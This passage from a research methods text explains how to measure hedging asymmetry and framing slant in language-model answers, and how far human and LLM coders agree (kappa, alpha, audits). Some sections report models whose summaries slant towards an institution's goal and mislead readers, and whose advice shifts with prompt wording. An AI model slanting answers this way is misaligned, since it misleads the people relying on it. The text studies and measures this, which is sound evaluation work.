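N⁻ and N⁺ are the numbers of adverse and favourable facts in the answer, and H⁻ and H⁺ are how many of each it hedges. The score runs from −1, when the answer hedges every benefit and no risk, to 1, when it hedges every risk and no benefit. A positive score means that the hedging makes the drug look better. The score is undefined if the answer contains only adverse or only favourable facts.

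Suppose two models each write an answer with six favourable and four adverse facts about a drug, and each hedges five of the ten.

| | Favourable facts hedged | Adverse facts hedged | Total hedged | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 10 | 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42 |
| Model B | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 10 | 0.25 − 0.67 = −0.42 |

Model A mostly casts doubt on the risks and Model B on the benefits, but a hedge count would rate their answers as equally cautious. The score uses rates because raw counts can mislead. An answer that hedged three of six benefits and two of four risks would score zero because it hedged half of each, even though it hedged more benefits than risks.

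To include boosters, a coder can score each hedged fact 1, each plain fact 0 and each boosted fact −1, then subtract the average for favourable facts from the average for adverse facts. This version ranges from −2 to 2.

Researchers should report the overall hedging rate next to the asymmetry score, because a model that rarely hedges will have a low score even if it hedges only risks. For example, if each answer contains ten favourable and ten adverse facts, and the model hedges one fact in 20, always a risk, its average score will be 0.1. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that found models make limited use of hedging language because they prioritise helpfulness and decisiveness.

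The same paper cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is more severe or the user sounds anxious. If severity also affects hedging, a difference in hedging between risks and benefits could come from the seriousness of the risks rather than from valence. Comparing severe risks with equally important benefits, such as a drug that prevents strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding, would help separate the two explanations.

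The asymmetry score overlaps with the wording score in *JANUS*, which rises when an answer softens an adverse fact. A hedge on a risk could therefore raise both scores, so the two increases would not be independent evidence of a slant.

### Subtracting warranted doubt

Some claims should be hedged. In a test case from *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer loses 10 points if it states that the tea works as well as other antidepressants, and gains 7 if it discusses the clinical trials while acknowledging that the effects are uncertain. A good answer must therefore hedge the benefit, so it gets a lower asymmetry score than one that oversells the tea.

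To measure slant, researchers have to subtract the doubt that the evidence warrants. If they have a source whose certainty they trust, they can score the source on the same facts and take the difference:

excess asymmetry = A(answer) − A(source).

Suppose that Models A and B were both summarising a review of the drug. The review hedges three of the four risks, which doctors have seen in only a few patients, and two of the six benefits, so its asymmetry is 3/4 − 2/6, or about 0.42. Subtracting this from each model's asymmetry gives an excess of 0.42 − 0.42 = 0 for Model A and −0.42 − 0.42, or about −0.83, for Model B. Model A's hedging matched the review's, although it had seemed to flatter the drug, while Model B's made the drug look worse than the review did.

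An answer with an excess of zero may still have hedged the wrong facts. Model A could have hedged a well-established risk and stated a doubtful one without a hedge, and its total would be the same. Researchers should therefore also report how many of the answer's hedges the source doesn't support, and how many doubtful facts the answer states without a hedge.

The source's hedges are also an imperfect measure of how strong its evidence is. Hyland found that hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines. Textbook writers mostly present accepted knowledge, while article writers have to persuade experts who may object. Even among articles, the rate ranged from 8.2 hedges per 1,000 words in electrical engineering to 20.0 in marketing. A model that turns a research article into advice for patients may reasonably drop some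 of its hedges, particularly those included out of politeness. Having experts rate the certainty of each fact would be better than counting the source's hedges.

When a test uses invented facts, researchers know in advance that confidence is unwarranted. In *What's in a Name?*, between 66% and 98% of the answers that treated an invented drug as real expressed no uncertainty, depending on the model and the type of name. This is strong evidence of too little hedging but not of valence, since the label doesn't record whether the missing doubt concerned benefits or risks.

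### Do models' hedges match their confidence?

When a user asks an open question, there may be no source to compare with the answer. The hedging can instead be compared with the model's own confidence. If a model has lower confidence about a drug's risks than about its benefits, hedging the risks more often would accurately reflect its uncertainty.

This baseline works best if the model's hedges have stable meanings. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people, but the word would still be informative if the model used it consistently at one level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 11 question datasets.

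The method has three steps:

1. The model answers each question, with an instruction to use at most one marker of uncertainty per sentence when it is unsure. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, extracts the markers. On 300 samples that Liu and Cohan annotated by hand, 97% of the markers it extracted were correct, and it missed none.
2. The original model answers the same question several more times. An LLM judge checks whether each new answer contradicts the sentence. The model's confidence in the sentence is 1 minus the share of contradictions, so three contradictions in ten new answers would give a confidence of 0.7.
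3. For each marker, Liu and Cohan average the confidence of all the sentences that contain it. They call the result the marker's internal confidence. Sentences without a hedge form a category of their own.

Within one dataset, the averages were fairly stable. Liu and Cohan used each marker's average from the training questions to predict the confidence of sentences in the test questions. The mean error across the 13 models was about 0.12 within a dataset (range 0.08 to 0.16) and 0.20 between datasets (range 0.12 to 0.29).

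The markers' average confidences were also close together, with a standard deviation within a dataset of only 8% to 29% of the mean. The two Gemini 3 models had the smallest spread, at 8%, which makes their low prediction errors less impressive. If a model's confidence were about 0.9 whichever hedge it used, that confidence would be easy to predict, but readers would learn nothing from its choice of hedge.

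Models tended to rank the markers in a similar order on different datasets. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell sharply for most models.

| Model | Rank correlation | Without unhedged sentences |
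|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

This suggests that whether a model hedges is a better indicator of its confidence than which hedge it uses. A three-level scale may still describe how certain an answer sounds, but "possibly" and "probably" may not correspond to different levels of confidence in the model.

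Comparing hedges across topics needs particular care because, for most models, the same marker went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations of up to 0.70. If a model is more accurate about a drug's benefits than its side effects, "probably" could indicate more confidence in a sentence about benefits. Estimating the model's confidence in each fact by sampling repeated answers is therefore safer than inferring it from the hedge.

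Liu and Cohan's study doesn't establish how models hedge in ordinary free-form answers. They prompted models for markers of uncertainty and discarded sentences with more than one marker. Their measure of confidence also captures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. They acknowledge that long answers may express uncertainty in ways that individual markers don't capture.

Using the source as the baseline for hedging tests whether readers get an accurate account of the evidence, while using the model's confidence tests whether the model reports its own uncertainty faithfully. A model that had learned to be overconfident about a drug's benefits could report its confidence faithfully and still overstate the evidence.

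## Do trained human coders agree, and do readers see what they code?

Two coders who read "just $8,900" may disagree about whether "just" makes the cost look smaller. If people often differ on these decisions, a count of favourable wordings depends on who did the coding as well as on what the model wrote. Researchers therefore have two or more people label the same answers independently and measure how often the labels match. But agreement alone doesn't show that a code matters, because trained coders could agree on a slant that ordinary readers never notice.

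### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of answers to which both coders give the same label. It is too generous, because two people who chose between "gain" and "loss" by tossing coins would agree on about half the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which we would expect them to agree if each kept their own overall rates but assigned the labels at random. If every answer is labeled either "gain" or "loss", and the coders label shares g₁ and g₂ of the answers "gain", then p_e = g₁g₂ + (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂).

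Plain kappa suits two coders and labels with no order, such as "gain", "loss", "both" and "not codable". It treats every disagreement as equally serious, which is a drawback for ordered codes such as −1, 0 and +1 for wording. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij),

where o_ij is the share of answers that get label i from one coder and label j from the other, e_ij is the share to expect by chance, and w_ij is the weight of that disagreement. Linear weights use the distance between the labels, |i − j|, and quadratic weights use its square.

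Suppose two coders label 90 sentences, each uses each of the three wording codes 30 times, and they disagree on 16 sentences. Unweighted kappa is 0.73 whatever the disagreements are. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.87 if every disagreement is between neighbouring codes, such as plain and favourable, but 0.47 if every one is between favourable and unfavourable. Giannouris and colleagues reported an average quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.87 when two of them scored 40 *JANUS* scenarios for quality from 0 to 3.

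Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between labels that different coders gave to the same answer, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For unordered labels, a disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0. For ordered labels, the researcher chooses a version that counts a disagreement as larger when the labels are further apart. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels, so it suits a study in which three people each code overlapping parts of the data.

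### When a model nearly always picks one frame

Suppose two coders agree on 85% of a model's answers. If each labels half the answers gain-framed, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. If each labels 90% gain-framed, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.17.

The table gives kappa for four levels of imbalance, with agreement fixed at 85%. "Loss labels matched" is the share of all "loss" labels for which the other coder also chose "loss". AC1, Kilem Gwet's alternative to kappa, calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of gain labels.

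| Answers each coder calls gain-framed | Chance agreement | Kappa | Loss labels matched | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.69 | 81% | 0.71 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.60 | 70% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.17 | 25% | 0.82 |

Researchers who code valence hope to detect models that strongly prefer one frame, and such a model's answers produce the imbalance in the last row. Coders who are equally careful with two models can get a kappa of 0.70 for the balanced one and 0.17 for the one-sided one. The lower kappa would wrongly suggest that they coded the one-sided model's answers less carefully.

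*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses real veterinary data in which two examiners judged from dogs' eyes whether the dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but 52 of those agreements were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data to split the agreements evenly between "yes" and "no", keeping the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Imbalance doesn't always make kappa low, though. The examiners also said "yes" to about nine in ten right eyes, but they disagreed on only one of 58, and kappa was 0.91.

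If one coder gives every answer the same label and the other doesn't, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of zero for a feature on which two raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases. If both coders give every answer the same label, the formula gives 0/0 and kappa is undefined.

A low kappa is a warning even when coders agree on most answers. Two people who each labelled one answer in ten "loss" at random would agree 82% of the time. The coders in the last row agreed 85% of the time. Among 200 answers, they would agree on "gain" for 165 and on "loss" for five, and disagree on 30. Their labels support the claim that gain frames are much more common than loss frames, but no claim about when the model switches to loss frames, because the coders mostly disagree about which answers those are.

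Alternative statistics can hide this problem. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that AC1 was steadier than kappa when one label dominated, but in the table AC1 rises to 0.82 while the coders match only a quarter of each other's loss labels. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is just raw agreement rescaled (2p_o − 1), so it is 0.70 in every row. Kowalska and colleagues recommend using such figures to help interpret kappa, not to replace it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together. For valence coding, the share of matched labels for each frame seems at least as useful.

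Alpha has the same weakness. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had three people recode texts from published studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 despite raw agreement above 85%. Alpha is also unstable when a label is rare. Suppose two coders label 100 answers as gain or loss frames. They agree on one loss frame, and each finds one more that the other calls a gain frame. Alpha is 0.49. If one coder changes one label so that they agree on a second loss frame, alpha rises to 0.80.

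Weighted kappa can also be low when ratings agree closely. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings on an ordered scale matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings were the same.

A better solution is to test the coders on a more balanced sample. Researchers could include answers to loss-worded prompts, which are likely to contain more loss frames, or select answers that a first coder labelled "loss". The resulting kappa measures how well coders tell the frames apart in that sample, so they should still report raw agreement for the model's ordinary answers.

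Kappa also doesn't show whether one coder leans towards a frame. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes two paradoxes identified by Feinstein and Cicchetti, one of which concerns coders with different overall rates. If one coder calls 90% of answers gain-framed, the other calls 75% gain-framed, and they agree on 85%, kappa is 0.50. If both coders call 90% gain-framed, the same agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. But when the gain rate is the study's result, a 15-point difference between coders is a serious problem, so researchers should publish each coder's rate.

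### How much agreement is enough?

Landis and Koch (1977) set the most common bands for kappa, calling values up to 0.2 slight, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Klaus Krippendorff set a stricter standard for alpha. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies it by treating labels as reliable at 0.80 or above, tentative from 0.67 to 0.79, and unreliable below 0.67. A value of 0.62 can therefore count as "substantial" under Landis and Koch's bands but "unreliable" under Krippendorff's standard.

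Some researchers set thresholds for raw agreement instead. Kimberly Neuendorf, for example, proposed that 90% agreement is widely acceptable and 80% is commonly acceptable. The coders in the example above have 85% agreement, so they pass the lower threshold whether their kappa is 0.70 or 0.17.

Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs for kappa "somewhat arbitrary", and the right cut-off depends on how researchers will use the labels. Many random errors are acceptable if researchers are averaging over thousands of answers, but not if they are listing the particular answers in which a model misled patients.

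### Training coders

Coders usually begin training with a pilot, applying a draft codebook to a small set of texts. They then compare labels, discuss disagreements, and revise any rule that caused confusion. Finally, they code new texts independently, and the researchers calculate agreement from that round.

*Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on coding free-form survey answers that also applies to models' answers. The codebook should define each code and include examples of when to use it and when not to. Coders should not know the hypothesis or, in an experiment, which condition a text came from. For language models, that means hiding which model wrote an answer and which prompt it received. A third coder can settle disagreements, or the first two can discuss them. When researchers don't have all the data coded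 twice, two or more people typically code 10 to 25% of it. Researchers should also explain to assistants why they must not use a language model to code the answers, since the results would then not be a human benchmark.

For *Examining Chinese Users’ Feedback Comments on HIV Self-testing Kits From e-Commerce Platforms*, three coders practised on 50 comments and then independently coded a new set of 50. They discussed their differences, and the researchers used their feedback to revise the codebook. The coders went through three such rounds and added a category along the way. The final alpha values ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across the nine categories, and each coder then labelled about 600 comments alone.

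Wu and colleagues trained two coders to identify gain and loss frames in TikTok videos about quitting vaping, using 50 videos from outside their sample. The coders settled their disagreements in three meetings and then independently coded 86 videos from the sample. Kappa was above 0.7 for every code. This suggests that people can code gain and loss frames consistently, at least in appeals to change behaviour.

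### What did a second round gain in the mpox study?

In a study by Kunjar and colleagues, two of the authors wrote a codebook with seven frames and independently recorded which frames appeared in each of 100 news articles about mpox. In the first round they agreed on 86% of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.57. After they discussed their disagreements and coded the articles again, they agreed on 95%, with an average kappa of 0.84.

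| Frame | Share of articles | Kappa, round 1 | Kappa, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual stigma and transmission routes | 38% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Racial disparities and stigmatising name | 12% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Epidemic preparedness and surveillance | 31% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Human-interest stories | 9% | 0.64 | 0.94 |
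| Broader health issues | 21% | 0.46 | 0.84 |

Some frames were hard to code, more likely because their definitions were broader than because they were rare. The preparedness frame, for instance, covers both calls for aggressive public health measures and resistance to them. Its kappa was only 0.48, though it appeared in 31% of articles, while the racial disparities frame appeared in 12% and had a kappa of 0.74. The same two coders agreed more on the simpler task of deciding whether 500 articles were really about mpox, with a kappa of 0.82 in the first round and 0.97 in the second.

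The improvement from 0.57 to 0.84 probably overstates what the coders learned, because in the second round they recoded only the articles they had disagreed on. If they had kept the labels they already agreed on and each tossed a coin for every disputed one, about half of the disputed labels would have matched, and overall agreement would have risen from 86% to about 93% without any learning. The discussion evidently did better than coin tosses, but coding new articles, as the HIV study did with new comments, would have been a much better test of whether the discussion made the codebook clearer.

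The two coders had also written the codebook together, so even the first-round figure may be higher than other coders would reach using it. The frames describe topics, not valence. "Public health failure" is clearly unfavourable to someone, but the coders recorded only whether it was present.

Coders sometimes disagree because they use different thresholds, not because they read the text differently. In an example from Kunjar and colleagues, two coders are both 70% certain that an article contains a frame, but one marks it as present at 60% certainty and the other only at 75%. The same could easily happen with wording valence if two coders notice a slight softening but only one thinks it is enough for a +1. Coders can fix this by agreeing on a common threshold and recording it in the codebook with borderline examples.

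### FRAMEBENCH-HPS: three people rate models' answers

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, published in October 2026, is the study that comes closest to measuring human agreement on the valence of models' answers. Its gain- and loss-worded prompts, which Zhang and colleagues call FRAMEBENCH-HPS, cover healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance of not getting one. Both end with "What should I do?"

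Seven models answered each prompt with a recommendation ("yes", "no" or "uncertain"), scores from 1 to 5 for risk, actionability and confidence, and a brief explanation. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording.

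Random variation explains little of this. In a smaller test with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers to the same prompt gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time, while answers to opposite frames did so 34.3% of the time. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the difference between frames to 6.7%. Telling the models to base their advice on the underlying probabilities reduced it only to 22.8%.

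These results concern how models react to frames. To find out whether the answers also read differently, Zhang and colleagues selected 140 pairs of answers, each consisting of one model's answers to the gain and loss versions of a prompt. Every pair came from a different scenario, with 20 pairs per model and equal numbers from each domain and probability level. Three annotators with computer science backgrounds independently rated each answer from 1 to 5 on three dimensions:

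- Risk presentation is how risky the answer makes the action look.
- Directiveness is how directly the answer guides the user towards a concrete step, which may be to take the action or to avoid it.
- Expressed certainty is how sure the answer sounds about its recommendation.

The annotators saw the scenario with neutral information about the probability. They did not know which model had written an answer, which frame its prompt had used, or what scores the model had given. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the three ratings for each answer and calculated an ordinal alpha over all 280 answers.

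| Dimension | Alpha | Gain prompt | Loss prompt | Shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk presentation | 0.572 | 3.24 | 3.51 | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.38) |
| Directiveness | 0.480 | 3.23 | 3.55 | +0.32 (0.14 to 0.49) |
| Expressed certainty | 0.419 | 3.36 | 3.44 | +0.08 (−0.09 to 0.24) |

Loss-worded prompts led to answers that made the action look riskier and gave more direct guidance. Both shifts were statistically significant, at about a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale, but the shift in expressed certainty was not significant. The models' own risk scores across the full set of prompts rose by a similar amount, 0.285 points, and rose most (0.535 points) when the chance of success was 20%.

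All three alphas are below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.67, so a single annotator's rating of a single answer is not dependable. This doesn't invalidate the average shifts, because the annotators didn't know which frame the prompt had used. Their random errors should therefore affect answers to both frames equally and mostly cancel out over 140 pairs. The median of three ratings is also more dependable than one rating. If the ratings behaved like ordinary measurements with random error, the average of three would have a reliability of roughly 0.80 for risk presentation, 0.73 for directiveness and 0.68 for expressed certainty.

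Low agreement is a bigger problem for the result on certainty. Noisy ratings make it harder to detect a real difference, and the interval includes shifts of up to 0.24 points, so the study doesn't show that framing leaves expressed certainty unchanged.

An explanation that repeated the prompt's "40% chance that it will not" could also have revealed the frame to the annotators. In addition, the ratings don't separate wording from advice. Answers to loss-worded prompts recommended "no" more often, and an answer that advises against an investment will probably make it look risky even if it describes every fact plainly. Zhang and colleagues treat the ratings as "aggregate perceptual evidence", not as definitive ground truth.

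Agreement was lowest for expressed certainty, even though hedges are visible in the text. This suggests that people may agree more readily on whether a sentence contains a hedge than on how certain a whole answer sounds. Coding specific details like this could therefore be more reliable than giving overall ratings, but the study didn't compare the two.

### Do readers notice what the codes measure?

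Giannouris and colleagues tested whether people find answers with high *JANUS* scores more misleading. They took the 25 pairs of neutral and goal-bearing summaries with the highest overall scores and the 25 pairs with the lowest.

Two annotators judged all 50 pairs, for a total of 100 judgments. They saw the reader's situation, the institution's goal, all six facts, and the two summaries in random order. They did not know the scores, the model, or which summary was which. For each pair, they answered two questions by choosing one summary or "neither":

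1. Which summary would make a reasonable reader more likely to do what the institution wants?
2. Which summary creates a more favourable impression than the complete evidence warrants?

Their instructions warned them not to call a summary misleading just because it was persuasive.

| Pairs | Goal-bearing summary more persuasive | Goal-bearing summary more misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 25 highest scores | 40 of 50 judgments (80%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
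| 25 lowest scores | 25 of 50 judgments (50%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |

The annotators called the goal-bearing summary more misleading four times as often when the score was high. The rank correlation between a pair's score and its number of "misleading" votes was 0.503 (p < 0.001). The codes therefore capture something people can see, at least in clear cases.

It is uncertain how far this extends to ordinary cases. Giannouris and colleagues left out the pairs with middling scores, which are presumably the hardest to judge, and a sample of only extremes tends to produce a higher correlation than a random one. Two annotators are also too few to represent readers in general. Because the overall score combines five measures, the test can't show whether the annotators responded to wording, order or something else. Giannouris and colleagues say that the test doesn't calibrate individual scores.

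The annotators had the complete evidence and a second summary for comparison, so they could see that "emergency safety net" described an exclusion. A family that received only the goal-bearing summary would have nothing to compare it with. The test therefore measures only whether informed people can recognise a slant. To measure whether the slant misleads uninformed people, researchers could show each participant one summary, ask how good the insurance plan seems and what it excludes, and compare the answers between summaries.

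The table also shows signs that the codes don't always match the annotators' impressions. In 44% of judgments on the highest-scoring pairs, the annotators did not choose the goal-bearing summary as the more misleading. In half of the judgments on the lowest-scoring pairs, they still found the goal-bearing summary more persuasive. Some of that persuasion may come from general praise, which the scores don't cover.

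### Is disagreement an error or a finding?

On one view, disagreement between coders is measurement error. The frame is in the text and the codebook defines it, so when coders differ, at least one has misread the text or the codebook. The remedy is more training and clearer rules until agreement passes a threshold, after which one coder can label the remaining answers. Another team using the same codebook should then get the same labels.

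The other view is that some disagreement reflects real differences in how people understand a text. Kunjar and colleagues regard such disagreement as part of the research process, although they also had their coders discuss their differences and reach a shared interpretation. Haaland and colleagues pass on a warning about "interpretative convergence", in which coders learn over repeated rounds to agree by ignoring ambiguity. Kappa rises, but the labels may become less representative of how other people would read the answer. Haaland and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how coders will discuss their differences, and documenting the procedure.

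Whether disagreement between coders is a mistake or a real difference in how people read an answer seems to depend on the code. Whether an answer says "80% survive" or "20% die", and which fact it puts first, are facts about the text, so a disagreement about either is almost certainly a mistake. But whether "just $8,900" makes a cost look small may depend on the reader's income, and whether an answer makes an investment look risky may depend on how much risk the reader is used to. If a third of readers find an answer alarming and the rest don't, training the coders until they all say "not alarming" would hide that difference.

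For codes of the second kind, researchers should publish the spread of ratings as well as a median or majority label. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same median as ratings of 1, 3 and 5, but an answer with the second set evidently affects different people differently. The annotators should also resemble the people who will read the answers, because three computer scientists may agree about a medical answer and still differ from patients.

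Researchers can partly separate error from real variation by having each annotator re-rate some answers a few weeks later, without seeing the earlier ratings. Annotators who contradict themselves are probably guessing or applying the codebook inconsistently, and more training may help. If annotators repeat their own ratings but still differ from one another, the researchers should report that difference as part of the results.

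## Do LLM coders agree with trained human coders?

An LLM can label thousands of sentences faster and more cheaply than people can, but its labels are useful only if they come close to a trained person's. Giannouris and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B, to code the wording of all 3,840 summaries in *JANUS*, then checked 100 of its judgments by hand.

### An audit of 100 wording codes

The table compares the manual labels with Qwen3-8B's. A label of +1 means the wording favours the institution's goal, and −1 means it works against that goal.

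| Manual label | Qwen3-8B: −1 | Qwen3-8B: 0 | Qwen3-8B: +1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| 0 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 32 |
| +1 | 1 | 2 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 34 | 33 | 100 |

The labels match in the 79 cases on the diagonal (30 + 24 + 25). The totals give the agreement to expect by chance:

p_e = 0.40 × 0.33 + 0.32 × 0.34 + 0.28 × 0.33 = 0.333.

Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.685, which counts as "substantial" under Landis and Koch's bands. Only three of the 21 disagreements are between −1 and +1, so linearly weighted kappa is higher, at 0.731.

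The disagreements mostly go one way, which neither figure shows. Qwen3-8B gave the higher code in 16 of the 21, meaning that it rated the wording as more favourable to the goal than the human did, and the lower code in the other five. A coder whose errors were equally likely to go either way would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. The average manual code is −0.12 and Qwen3-8B's is 0, a gap of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average wording shift in *JANUS* was 0.202, but a constant lean would cancel out of a shift and distort only the scores of single summaries.

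The 79% is also not the agreement rate for the full data, because Giannouris and colleagues drew about a third of the sample from each of Qwen3-8B's three labels. This was a sensible way to test all three codes, since most labels in the full data are +1 and a random sample would have contained few of the others. But the human agreed with 91% of the −1 labels, 71% of the 0 labels and 76% of the +1 labels, so the overall rate depends on how common each label is.

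Suppose that Qwen3-8B labels 60% of all matches +1, 30% of them 0 and 10% of them −1. The expected agreement is then

0.60 × 0.758 + 0.30 × 0.706 + 0.10 × 0.909 = 0.757,

and kappa falls to about 0.59. The lean grows, because the +1 labels that the human rejected now count for more. Qwen3-8B's average code would be 0.50, while the audit implies that a human's would be about 0.28. These percentages are invented, but researchers who know the real ones can make the same correction.

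Giannouris and colleagues did the audit themselves. They report one set of manual labels, with no second coder and no training, so the kappa of 0.685 can't be compared with the agreement between trained people. If two trained people would reach 0.70 on the same sentences, Qwen3-8B is about as good as a person, but if they would reach 0.90, it is much worse. Similarly, the 16 to 5 split shows only that Qwen3-8B leans towards the goal relative to this auditor, who may have been unusually strict.

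A separate audit checked the earlier step, in which Qwen3-8B matches sentences to facts. The researchers randomly selected 100 sentences or bullet points from all the models' summaries and decided whether each of the six facts was present. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in 587 of the 600 decisions (kappa = 0.881). Most of those decisions were easy, since both labelled the fact absent in 533 of them. Qwen3-8B missed 11 of the 65 matches that the researchers found, mainly compressed paraphrases and clauses that combined two facts. It added only two false matches.

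*JANUS* reports inclusion rates of 98% to 99% even though 17% of matches were missed. This is probably because most of the missed sentences repeated a fact that the summary had already stated clearly. If so, the misses hardly affect the scores for selection and order, but they could affect the score for emphasis, which counts repeated mentions.

### Visible features and broad frames

The two audits suggest that an LLM coder is better at finding a fact than at judging its wording. Kunjar and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested several kinds of program on the two tasks from their mpox study, judging whether an article was relevant and detecting its frames.

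The simplest program, Naïve Bayes, learns which words tend to appear with each label and ignores their order. BERT and DeBERTa are small transformers, neural networks that use a word's context but don't write text. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B are LLMs that anyone can download, and Claude Sonnet 4.0 is a closed LLM from 2025. Naïve Bayes, BERT, DeBERTa and one version of Llama learned from articles the first author had labelled. The other LLMs received only instructions.

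| Coder | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, average of seven frames |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve Bayes | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| BERT | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| DeBERTa | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Llama, instructions only | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Llama, with training | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Human coders, round 1 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Human coders, round 2 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The word-counting program did better than every LLM on relevance, presumably because an article that repeats the word "monkeypox" is probably about the disease. It did worst on frames but still agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B (80%), because most frames are absent from most articles and a program can score well by rarely reporting one. The open LLMs instead often reported frames that were not there.

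Claude's kappa also varied widely by frame. It was 0.95 for the frame about racial disparities and the virus's stigmatising name, and 0.88 for human-interest stories, but only 0.42 for epidemic preparedness. The human coders had trouble with preparedness too, with a kappa of 0.48 in their first round. On the frame about sexual stigma, however, they reached 0.66 in that round, while Claude reached only 0.47, less than DeBERTa's 0.61. An unclear codebook can't fully explain that gap, because people using the same codebook agreed fairly well.

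Kunjar and colleagues conclude that manual coding consistently beat the LLMs. That holds for the second round, but by then the two coders had discussed the articles on which they disagreed. Claude's 0.63 is slightly better than the 0.57 they reached before that discussion. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers measured Claude against the first author's final labels and the first-round coders against each other. Still, the study suggests that an LLM with written instructions can perform about as well as a careful person who has not yet discussed the hard cases.

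The researchers tried to give LLMs something like that discussion by providing human feedback, having a model check the labels, and breaking each frame into simpler questions, but the gains were marginal. They also had an LLM write its own codebook. Some frames in it closely resembled the human ones, yet the same model produced different labels when it applied the two codebooks. An LLM coder should therefore use the human coders' codebook rather than a paraphrase that seems equivalent.

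### Coding what models write

News articles differ from chatbot answers, so a closer test comes from Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. They studied how 14 models respond when a user challenges an answer, for example by calling it baseless. Llama 3.3 70B coded all 32,340 replies with a codebook that has four layers:

- Claim outcome: the reply maintains, modifies (softens), abandons or replaces the original claim.
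- Authority positioning: the model keeps its authority, transfers it to an outside expert or source, or yields to the user.
- Social strategy: the reply validates the user, stays neutral or resists.
- Evidential support: the reply offers a bare assertion, reasoning, a general appeal to authority or a named source.

An expert labelled 320 of the replies with the same codebook. A second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the LLM's. The experts also recorded whether each reply contained an explicit apology.

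| Code | LLM and expert (320 replies) | Two experts (100 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim outcome | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Authority positioning | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Social strategy | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Evidential support | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Average of the four layers | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Explicit apology | 0.94 | 0.91 |

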